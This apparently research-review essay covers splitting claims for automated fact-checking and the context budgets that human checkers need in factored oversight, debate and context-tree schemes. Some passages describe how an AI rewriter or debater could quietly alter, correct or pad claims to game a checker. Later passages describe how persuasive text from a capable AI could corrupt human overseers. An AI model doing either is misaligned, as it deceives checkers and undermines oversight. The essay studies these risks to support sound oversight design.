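| Result | Share of claims | Acceptable? |
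|---|---|---|
| No context was missing | 16.3% | Yes |
| Both versions supported, and the short claim's evidence supports both | 47.6% | Yes |
| Both versions supported, but the short claim's evidence doesn't support the full one | 7.9% | No |
| Only the short claim's search found good evidence, which supports both versions | 5.8% | Yes |
| Short claim supported, full claim not | 6.5% | No |
| Full claim supported, short claim not | 5.0% | No |
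| Neither version supported | 10.8% | Yes |

The third row covers claims that the verifier accepts for the wrong reason. If a text calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", a splitter may produce "Miller has been described as an architect". The verifier could then confirm the claim using a page about a different Miller, who designs buildings. The verdict is the same as it would be with the right evidence, but anyone who reads the evidence will be misled.

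Claimify had acceptable results for about 80.5% of claims with either Google or Bing, compared with 78% to 79% for three other methods. The advantage is small, and over one of those methods it was not statistically significant with Bing. Adding context reversed the verdict for a similar share of claims, 11.5% to 13.5%, across all four methods and both search engines.

Not all of these reversals show that the short claim misled the verifier. $C_{\max}$ says more than $C$, so the verifier may have rejected $C_{\max}$ because it couldn't confirm an added detail, as with Ann Jansson's birthday. Differences between the two searches may also have caused some reversals. The rate is best read as a rough estimate for GPT-4o, the 2024 model that did the extracting and the judging.

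The test can also miss context that matters. In the hospital case, it would expose the problem with checker B's claim only if the rewriter had seen the blood test and mentioned the patient's kidneys in $C_{\max}$. In the experiment, the rewriter read only the user's question and the five sentences before the claim.

Claimify also uses a language model to judge whether readers of the context would probably agree on what a sentence means, and discards the sentence if they wouldn't. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both ways, or that each benefited in one. If the context says that A makes solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, the model can choose a reading. If it says only that both are "environmental pioneers", Claimify discards the sentence. The molecular method instead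 relies on the model's own memory to work out which people share a name, which Metropolitansky and Larson think risks adding errors.

### How finely to split

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a system could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They therefore don't score methods on how small the claims are.

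Leaving a text whole is also risky. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that a verifier judging a three-part claim as a whole may accept it when the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same mistake when a splitting model had left several statements together.

Splitting prevents this only if the system combines the verdicts sensibly. Hu and colleagues combine scores between 0 and 1 using the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores, and accept a text if the result is above 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, so the system accepts the text even though one of its three parts scored low. They chose this rule because using the lowest score would make the system too sensitive to a single mistake by the verifier. In *CREDENCE*, by contrast, one refuted part refutes the whole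 claim, and one unclear part makes an otherwise supported claim unclear.

Hu and colleagues compared leaving claims from Wikipedia whole with three ways of splitting them. The results are balanced accuracies, where guessing scores 50%.

| Average number of claims after splitting | Weaker verifier | Stronger verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no splitting) | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
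| 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

The weaker verifier gained about two points from the finest splitting, and the stronger one lost nine. Their explanation is that smaller claims are easier to judge, but splitting and searching introduce errors. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on a claim of complexity $k$, and $e$ the chance that one search goes wrong. If the original text has complexity $k_o$, the pieces have complexity $k_d$, and $E$ is the total error from splitting and from all the searches, then splitting helps when

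$$A(k_d)(1-E) > A(k_o)(1-e).$$

If $e$ is 5% and $E$ is 15%, a weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on pieces improves from 57% to 68% overall. For a strong verifier whose accuracy rises only from 90% to 95%, overall accuracy falls from about 86% to 81%.

The length of the text also matters. In another experiment, the researchers joined one to nine sentences into a text and split it into a fixed number of claims. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

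| Sentences in the text | F1 without splitting | Best F1 with splitting | F1 with nine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 (2 claims) | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (3 or 4 claims) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (6 claims) | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only did harm. Longer texts benefited from splitting, but the best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. Splitting the nine-sentence texts into nine claims removed the whole gain.

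These verifiers are old, and other results from 2024 fit the same pattern. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that judging claims in pieces made almost no difference for GPT-4 but cost two to four times as much. Splitting can still hurt newer systems, though. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made verdicts on numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some subquestions about side issues drew the model's reasoning away from the main point. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) trained a system to match the size of the claims to the verifier, which raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing ways of splitting.

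The evidence attached to each claim may matter more than the claim's size. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours posted on Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Human annotators marked the shortest passages in news articles that settled each smaller claim. A language model then judged whether each whole rumour was true.

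| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims, their correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims, their correct verdicts, and a matching passage for each | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims and a matching passage for each, without verdicts | 0.549 |

The model clearly improved only when it had both the matching passages and the correct verdicts on every smaller claim, which a real system wouldn't have. When a language model predicted those verdicts on a smaller test set, F1 was 0.596 with matching passages and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated. On a separate collection of claims, splitting without verdicts or matching passages lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

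Akhter and colleagues also conclude that withholding a verdict does less damage than giving a wrong one. A cautious predictor that declined to judge 35% of the smaller claims led to almost the same final score as one that declined 16%, although it was considerably worse at judging them than the other. However, its caution would do little to reassure a doctor approving a dose, because it recognised only 4% of the false claims, while the other predictor recognised 31%.

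### From encyclopedic facts to arguments

Some of this should apply to people too. A human checker who reads "Ann Jansson was a medallist" can confuse two women as easily as a model can, and may also reject a true claim because of an unnecessary date. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which lists of questions and answers about a claim helped online workers check facts more accurately. In a study by Choi and colleagues, people who compared two answers to a question preferred the rewritten sentence in 730 cases and the original in 426. But they were choosing the better presentation of a correct answer, so the study doesn't show that rewriting helps people detect false answers. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether smaller claims help journalists find the disputed part of a story or just give them more to read.

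The results on splitting suggest that a verifier who can already judge the whole text well should do so. Proposals such as debate are meant for arguments that no person can read in full, which are closer to the nine-sentence texts than to the single sentences. The stronger verifier's nine-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how people would handle a very long argument, though it suggests that splitting an already manageable step would be a mistake.

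Encyclopedic facts are also unusually easy to separate, because most are about one named subject and each can have its own evidence. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia after a pilot study found news and literary text much harder to rewrite. Even within Wikipedia, medical and mathematical articles gave annotators more trouble than popular history. Claims in a dosing argument depend on technical background and on the other claims around them, so the proportion of them that nobody can rewrite with small edits would probably be well above 10%.

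Who rewrites the claims may matter most. In fact-checking, the model that rewrites a claim normally has nothing to gain from the verdict, but it still makes mistakes. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, 11% of one method's claims did not follow from the source text, compared with 1% of Claimify's. An AI system that defends its own argument also has a motive to make such mistakes.

The rewriter could, for instance, correct an error in a claim without flagging the change. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a biography that gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the rewriter corrects the date, the verifier accepts the claim and the biography gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Huang also warns that a splitter can raise a score by repeating true claims in different words. This works when the score is the share of claims that pass, but not under Ought's weakest-link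 rule, where an extra true claim can't make up for a false one. A debater who rewrites an opponent's claim could add a doubtful detail so that the checker rejects it.

Huang addresses altered claims by testing each one against the original text as well as outside evidence. A human checker could also compare each claim with the original sentence and its paragraph, but would then have to do some of the reading that splitting was supposed to avoid. Claimify makes the comparison easier by putting inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". In a debate, the opponent could dispute anything in the brackets before a checker sees the claim. The brackets don't show what the rewriter left out, so the opponent would also need to be allowed to restore missing words, such as those about the patient's kidneys.

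## How much context a checkable step needs

Even a carefully rewritten claim can leave out something a checker needs, so most schemes also show the checker some of the surrounding text. Whoever runs the scheme has to set a context budget, in characters or in time. Experiments with people have used very different budgets, but few have measured how the amount of context changes their judgements.

### The budgets that experimenters chose

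| Experiment | Budget for one step | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading questions (Ought, 2018) | Usually 90 seconds | Reading a short text, then replying or asking a subquestion |
| Programming relay | Ten minutes | Reading the problem, notes and code, and adding to them |
| Question trees about music reviews | 650 characters and up to six questions | A few quotations, plus experts' answers |
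| Film-review steps | 400 to 600 characters besides the claim | Quotations or subclaims in support, and quotations against |
| Physics debates | 250 characters for an argument and 250 for objections; ten minutes for the judge | Two to four short claims per argument, with earlier rounds available |

The tasks are too different for the table to show which budget is best. Relay players had to write code within their ten minutes, while a judge of music reviews could question two experts who had read everything. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 14,000 characters in ten minutes, more than 20 times the music judge's limit, but some relay players still ran out of time.

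Ought came to prefer limiting characters rather than time after its first experiments with groups. In seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on SAT reading questions. Ought (2018) reports that the 90-second limit forced people to divide the questions but also made them frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary. It thought 400 characters of reading and writing might be a better limit. People can read about 2,000 characters in 90 seconds, so under the new limit they would see much less text but have time to think about it.

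A character limit also makes mistakes easier to interpret than a time limit does, because someone who goes wrong in 90 seconds may have lacked context or may just have been rushed. In these sessions, questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split them up.

### When further text stops changing the verdict

The context a claim needs is the smallest amount after which further text stops changing the checker's verdict. Let $K_n$ be the first $n$ characters of the context $K$, in the order in which the checker would read it. The needed amount for a claim $c$ is then

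$$N(c)=\min\{\,n : V(c,K_m)=V(c,K)\ \text{for every } m\ge n\,\},$$

where $V(c,K_m)$ is the verdict after $m$ characters and $V(c,K)$ is the verdict with everything. If $N(c)$ is zero, the claim is self-contained.

The condition "for every $m\ge n$" matters because a verdict can change and then change back. In the hospital case, checker B accepts the dose limit at first, then rejects it after reading about the patient's failing kidneys. Suppose B later reads a note that the laboratory mixed up two patients' blood samples and this patient's kidneys are fine, and so accepts the limit again. B's first verdict matched the final one only by luck, and the needed context includes everything up to and including the note about the mix-up.

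The amount of context a checker needs can vary widely, as it did in the film reviews. About 300 characters would have corrected some of the misleading quotations that Ought examined, but a short quotation could not easily convey the signs that the "high-school activists" were really adults.

Suppose, as before, that the quotations make the claim about the activists 60% likely and that each sign lowers the claim's odds by a quarter. Suppose also that a 5,000-character review contains ten evenly spaced signs, each of which takes 60 characters to quote.

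| Verdict | Signs needed | Text needed if someone picks out the signs | Text needed if the checker reads from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is probably false | 2 | 120 characters | About 1,000 characters |
| The claim is less than 10% likely | 10 | 600 characters | About 5,000 characters |

How much context a checker needs depends on how precise the verdict must be and who chooses the text. An honest opponent who has read the review can cut the checker's reading to about an eighth. The real signs were presumably weaker than these or harder to quote, because the checkers accepted the claim even though the rebutter had 200 characters.

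A checker can't tell from the text they have whether more text would change their verdict. Experimenters can estimate how much text is enough by giving similar people different amounts and seeing where the verdicts level off.

### What happens when people see more

In an experiment of this kind, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019, *Dropping the Baton?*) asked Mechanical Turk workers to find the target of a fictional terrorist attack using 15 intelligence reports, most of them about 400 words long. Ten contained useful evidence and five were decoys about similar crimes. Every worker also received some known facts, including the attackers' names and the time of the attack.

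In the first step, workers judged which reports were relevant. Some saw one report, some saw three and some saw all 15. Three workers rated each report, and the majority decided.

| Reports each worker saw | Relevant reports kept, out of 10 | Decoys kept, out of 5 | Correct decisions, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 or 3 | 13 or 11 |
| 15 | 10 | 4 | 11 |

The paper gives two different numbers for how many decoys workers kept when they saw three reports. With either number, the totals are modest, since keeping every report would have produced ten correct decisions.

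The extra text fixed some mistakes caused by missing context. Two relevant reports referred to the terrorists by aliases that were explained only in a different report, so a worker who saw just one report couldn't make the connection. But workers who saw more also made false connections. One kept a report about a Dutch passport because another report mentioned a phone call from the Netherlands. The call was linked to the attack, but the passport was connected to a different crime.

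Workers also paid less attention when they saw more reports. They had to explain each rating, and one of the 45 people who saw a single report wrote a careless explanation, compared with four of the 15 who saw three reports and two of the three who saw them all. However, the last group was tiny, and each person in it had to write 15 explanations, so the writing may have tired them more than the reading.

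The best amount of context varied between steps of the same investigation. Workers extracting facts overlooked more when they were given more text. Those given one report each took something from every relevant report, while of the two groups given larger batches, one completely ignored three relevant reports and the other ignored five. When workers had to choose between possible targets, seeing several at once helped them rule out unlikely ones.

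Nobody found the right target, the New York Stock Exchange, because earlier steps had lost the evidence for it. The people who saw one item at a time settled on an apartment in Queens, and those who saw everything chose Springfield, Virginia. Li and colleagues thought the second group had reasoned better, although its answer was farther from the truth. The experiment covered only one mystery, and the groups started the later steps with different material, so it is better evidence that a trade-off exists than of how much context is best.

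More text also may not make people agree. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context. In their main set of judgements, 50 people rated each of about 500 pairs of sentences, with no sentence longer than 20 words. A typical question was whether a firm must be a business if someone is starting work there.

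Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether the disagreement was just noise by setting aside ten ratings for each pair and using the rest to predict them. They compared a model in which ratings cluster around one value with a model that allows several clusters. One cluster was enough for most pairs, but where the two models differed, the model with several clusters usually predicted the unseen ratings better. A new group of people would therefore probably have split similarly on those pairs.

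Context can still change individual verdicts. Suppose half the checkers think a claim is 90% likely and half think it is 60% likely, and removing a paragraph of context lowers their estimates to 40% and 10%. Everyone has gone from accepting the claim to rejecting it, but the two groups' estimates are still 30 points apart. Experimenters testing whether checkers have enough text should therefore look for verdicts that stay the same as they are given more text, since the checkers may never all agree.

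Some disagreements come from missing text. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines how people judge the relation between two neighbouring pieces of text, such as whether one gives the cause of the other, which is similar to judging a step in an argument. Workers saw only one or two sentences before and after each pair. In a sample of 100 pairs labelled by the same three people, the researchers attributed about a third of the differences to ambiguity. In one extract from a novel, the workers couldn't tell how the characters were related or what was happening, so they made different assumptions about the rest of the story.

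People who rate online comments for toxicity have the same difficulty. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) notes that a harsh comment may seem acceptable to someone who imagines it as a reply to a worse one. It also cites earlier work in which people's judgements of most comments changed once they saw more background. The findings are compatible if context changes people's verdicts considerably but many of their disagreements remain.

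### Letting checkers ask for more

A fixed budget gives every step the same amount of text, although some need hardly any and others need pages. Letting checkers fetch what they need would be more efficient, but they have to notice that something is missing. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) found that online workers were right 97% of the time when they had to combine several pieces of information to answer a question, but only 67% of the time when they had to recognise that a question required several steps of reasoning. Checker B might similarly combine a dose limit with a blood test correctly, but not think to ask for the blood test.

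A **pointer** is a link to a piece of text that a worker can open or pass on unread. Ought (2018) gives the example of a worker asked why the hero of a novel crashed the car. The novel is too long to paste into the question, but the worker can give helpers a pointer to it and ask each to look at a small part. Ought built pointers into Mosaic, a web app for creating trees of questions and answers.

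With a budget of 400 characters each, 13 workers could cover a 5,000-character review. This would work well if one sentence gave the activists' ages, because whoever found it could report it. If there were only scattered hints, someone would have to weigh 13 reports against each other. To fit within that person's budget, each report could be only about 30 characters long, which is barely enough for "one of them finished college".

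Pointers also make it tempting to read everything. In early trials, Ought asked its staff and helpers to avoid opening too many pointers, but later let participants do whatever the software allowed. Ought doesn't seem to have published a comparison of people's accuracy with and without pointers.

In OpenAI's physics debates, debaters could number a piece of text and then use the number in its place, as in Barnes and colleagues' example "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". A number in brackets takes three characters, while "the volume of ice and air below the waterline" takes 45, so a debater could fit much more into 250 characters. The judge could trust that the number matched the original text but still had to look it up. Replacing an ambiguous phrase with a number didn't make it clearer.

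Judges of the physics debates could also look back at earlier rounds. The two debaters together could write up to 1,000 characters of arguments and objections per round, so five rounds could be as long as a film review. Fourteen would take about ten minutes to read, leaving no time to think. Even so, the transcript grows much more slowly than the full argument. If every round offers four claims to explore, five rounds follow one of 1,024 possible paths. The judge can see how the dispute reached the final claim but learns nothing from the other paths.

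In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tested a way to give each worker an overview without asking anyone to read everything. They divided a 4,193-word crime story into 29 segments and a 104-minute film into 30, then asked online workers how important each segment was.

In the story, two police officers disagree about whether a man was already dead when they reached him in a burning apartment. One officer had just been handling snow, so the dead man's skin felt warm to him. Someone who reads only the scene with the snow has no reason to think the snow matters.

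In the first phase, workers summarised small groups of neighbouring segments. Other workers chose the best summaries and combined them until one covered the whole plot. In the second phase, workers read down from that summary to the part they were judging, then rated the events in it. Each rating could count for no more than the part of the plot it belonged to, so a dramatic scene in a minor subplot didn't get too high a score.

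Verroios and Bernstein compared the results with rankings by four experienced reviewers. In picking up to eight of the film's most important scenes, the context tree was roughly three to four times as accurate as ratings by people who had seen only a few scenes. For the top six, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of ratings by people who had watched the whole film. For the story, people who had read all of it did significantly better than the tree, but the gap was fairly small. Showing workers only the top summary worked nearly as well as the full tree for the story, but for the film the summary left out too much.

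| What workers saw | Cost for the film | Cost for the story |
|---|---|---|
| A few segments | $60 | $22 |
| A few segments, with summaries from the tree | $210 | $70 |
| Everything | $80 | $40 |

A context tree was therefore a poor bargain for works this short, since it cost more than having people read or watch everything. The case for it rests on texts that nobody can finish. Suppose a text has $n$ segments that each take $T$ minutes to read, $r$ people judge each segment, and each summary combines $b$ items. Judging the segments separately takes $Trn$ minutes of work, and Verroios and Bernstein estimate that the tree takes

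$$2Trn+3Tr\,\frac{n-1}{b-1}.$$

For a long text, this is about $2+3/(b-1)$ times as much work, or three times as much when $b=4$, and the ratio stays the same as the text gets longer. The amount one person reads grows slowly. With four items to a summary, a text of a million segments has about ten levels, so a worker at the bottom would read about ten summaries.

In the hospital example, the top summary might mention that the patient has failing kidneys, so a checker with the dosing guide would know to look for a sentence about kidneys. But whoever summarised the blood tests would have to keep the kidney result, perhaps without knowing that anyone planned to prescribe this drug. A plot summary works well for judging which scenes matter, but a claim's truth may depend on a detail that most summaries would omit.

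Workers also tend to trust what others give them. In Li and colleagues' mystery, one of the terrorists owned a carpet shop, but a worker wrote that he would be picking up a carpet there. Five people who couldn't see the original report later wrote accounts of the plot from the resulting notes, and four repeated the mistake. A pointer from each summary to its source would at least let a suspicious checker read the original.

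### The risk of showing too much

A checker who reads more can also encounter more text written to manipulate them. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) sorts proposals for human oversight by how much a person may see. With high-bandwidth oversight, a person has 15 minutes to a day for each task and may read as much as they can in that time. With low-bandwidth oversight, they may see only inputs from a fixed, limited set, though they can pass other material on unread.

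The limit is this strict because some text, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might turn a helper against the task. In a large tree, that helper could then send the same text to others. If there are few enough possible inputs, developers can try to verify in advance that none of them has this effect.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the limit, guessed that $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and $10^{30}$ probably wouldn't. Saunders estimates that this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. Testing $10^8$ inputs for a minute each would take one person about 190 years without a break. A large team could manage that, but it couldn't test $10^{30}$ inputs.

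When experts used their full allowance, Ought's film-review checkers read at least 400 characters, or about 70 words. By Christiano's estimate, even people who saw too little to tell schoolchildren from adults had seen more than was safe.

Such a low limit would also waste much of what people know. Saunders notes that people who see a whole task use knowledge they can't put into words. For instance, a translator who can read only a few words at a time will translate badly. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped that overseers could learn to safely use outside help, such as ordinary translators.

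Christiano also tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and then that the edges of one ear meet at an angle of 60 degrees. If they still disagree at the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. After three rounds, he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. The judge needs very little context because every dispute ends in a pixel whose colour doesn't depend on its surroundings, but a dispute about a film critic's irony can't be reduced to a check like that.

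Saunders gives no experimental evidence that a few paragraphs can corrupt a person. Li and colleagues ran a milder test with decoys that were written to mislead. The group that saw all 15 reports accepted four of the five decoys, compared with two for the group that saw one report at a time. Short texts can mislead too, as the quotations about the activists did. In the human experiments so far, missing context looks like the bigger problem. An AI system much more persuasive than any person could change that, and a longer budget would give it more room to persuade. Giving its opponent an equal budget would help only if the opponent could spot the manipulation.

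### Why some steps need more than others

A step is easiest to check in isolation when the checker can see its whole state, meaning everything it depends on, at once. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed in 2018 how far people can divide a task when the state is easy to pass along. He used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which running a program means simplifying an expression by fixed rules. Elkins worked through two short expressions as a series of small questions while software recorded what he did. Using only the recorded answers, the software could then evaluate every other expression in the language.

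Each of Elkins's small steps could stand alone because the rules never depended on the program's purpose, and pointers could replace the parts of the state that a step didn't need to examine. When a state is too large to show, by contrast, any short description of it is ambiguous, as in the debates about long computations. Elkins also knew the rules beforehand, so his demonstration doesn't show that people could discover how to divide a problem this way.

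A step also needs more context when its evidence is spread far apart. In the terrorist mystery, a checker could not understand an alias without the report that explained it. If 15 reports are sorted at random into groups of three, any two reports end up together only 14% of the time, and any three only about 1% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore grouped reports that mentioned the same names and places, but this can miss a connection when the same person appears under different names. In the hospital, a program that matches words might never group a page headed "renal impairment" with a note about the patient's kidneys.

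Unfamiliar concepts are harder to deal with, because a checker may need weeks to learn them. Ought's 2018 talk gives the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has solved many easier problems and developed a feel for the subject. Someone with 15 minutes would need all of that knowledge made explicit, and Ought admitted it wasn't clear how to do this. One suggestion was to translate the relevant parts of the book into large linked structures of meaning, which other workers could question piece by piece.

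A checker's own knowledge can therefore matter as much as the budget. Suppose checker B receives the guide's sentence about weak kidneys and a blood test that reports high creatinine. A pharmacist knows that healthy kidneys remove creatinine from the blood and would reject the dose limit. Someone who has never heard of creatinine may read both documents and still accept the limit. One sentence explaining the test would help that person, while another twenty pages of the patient's file might not.
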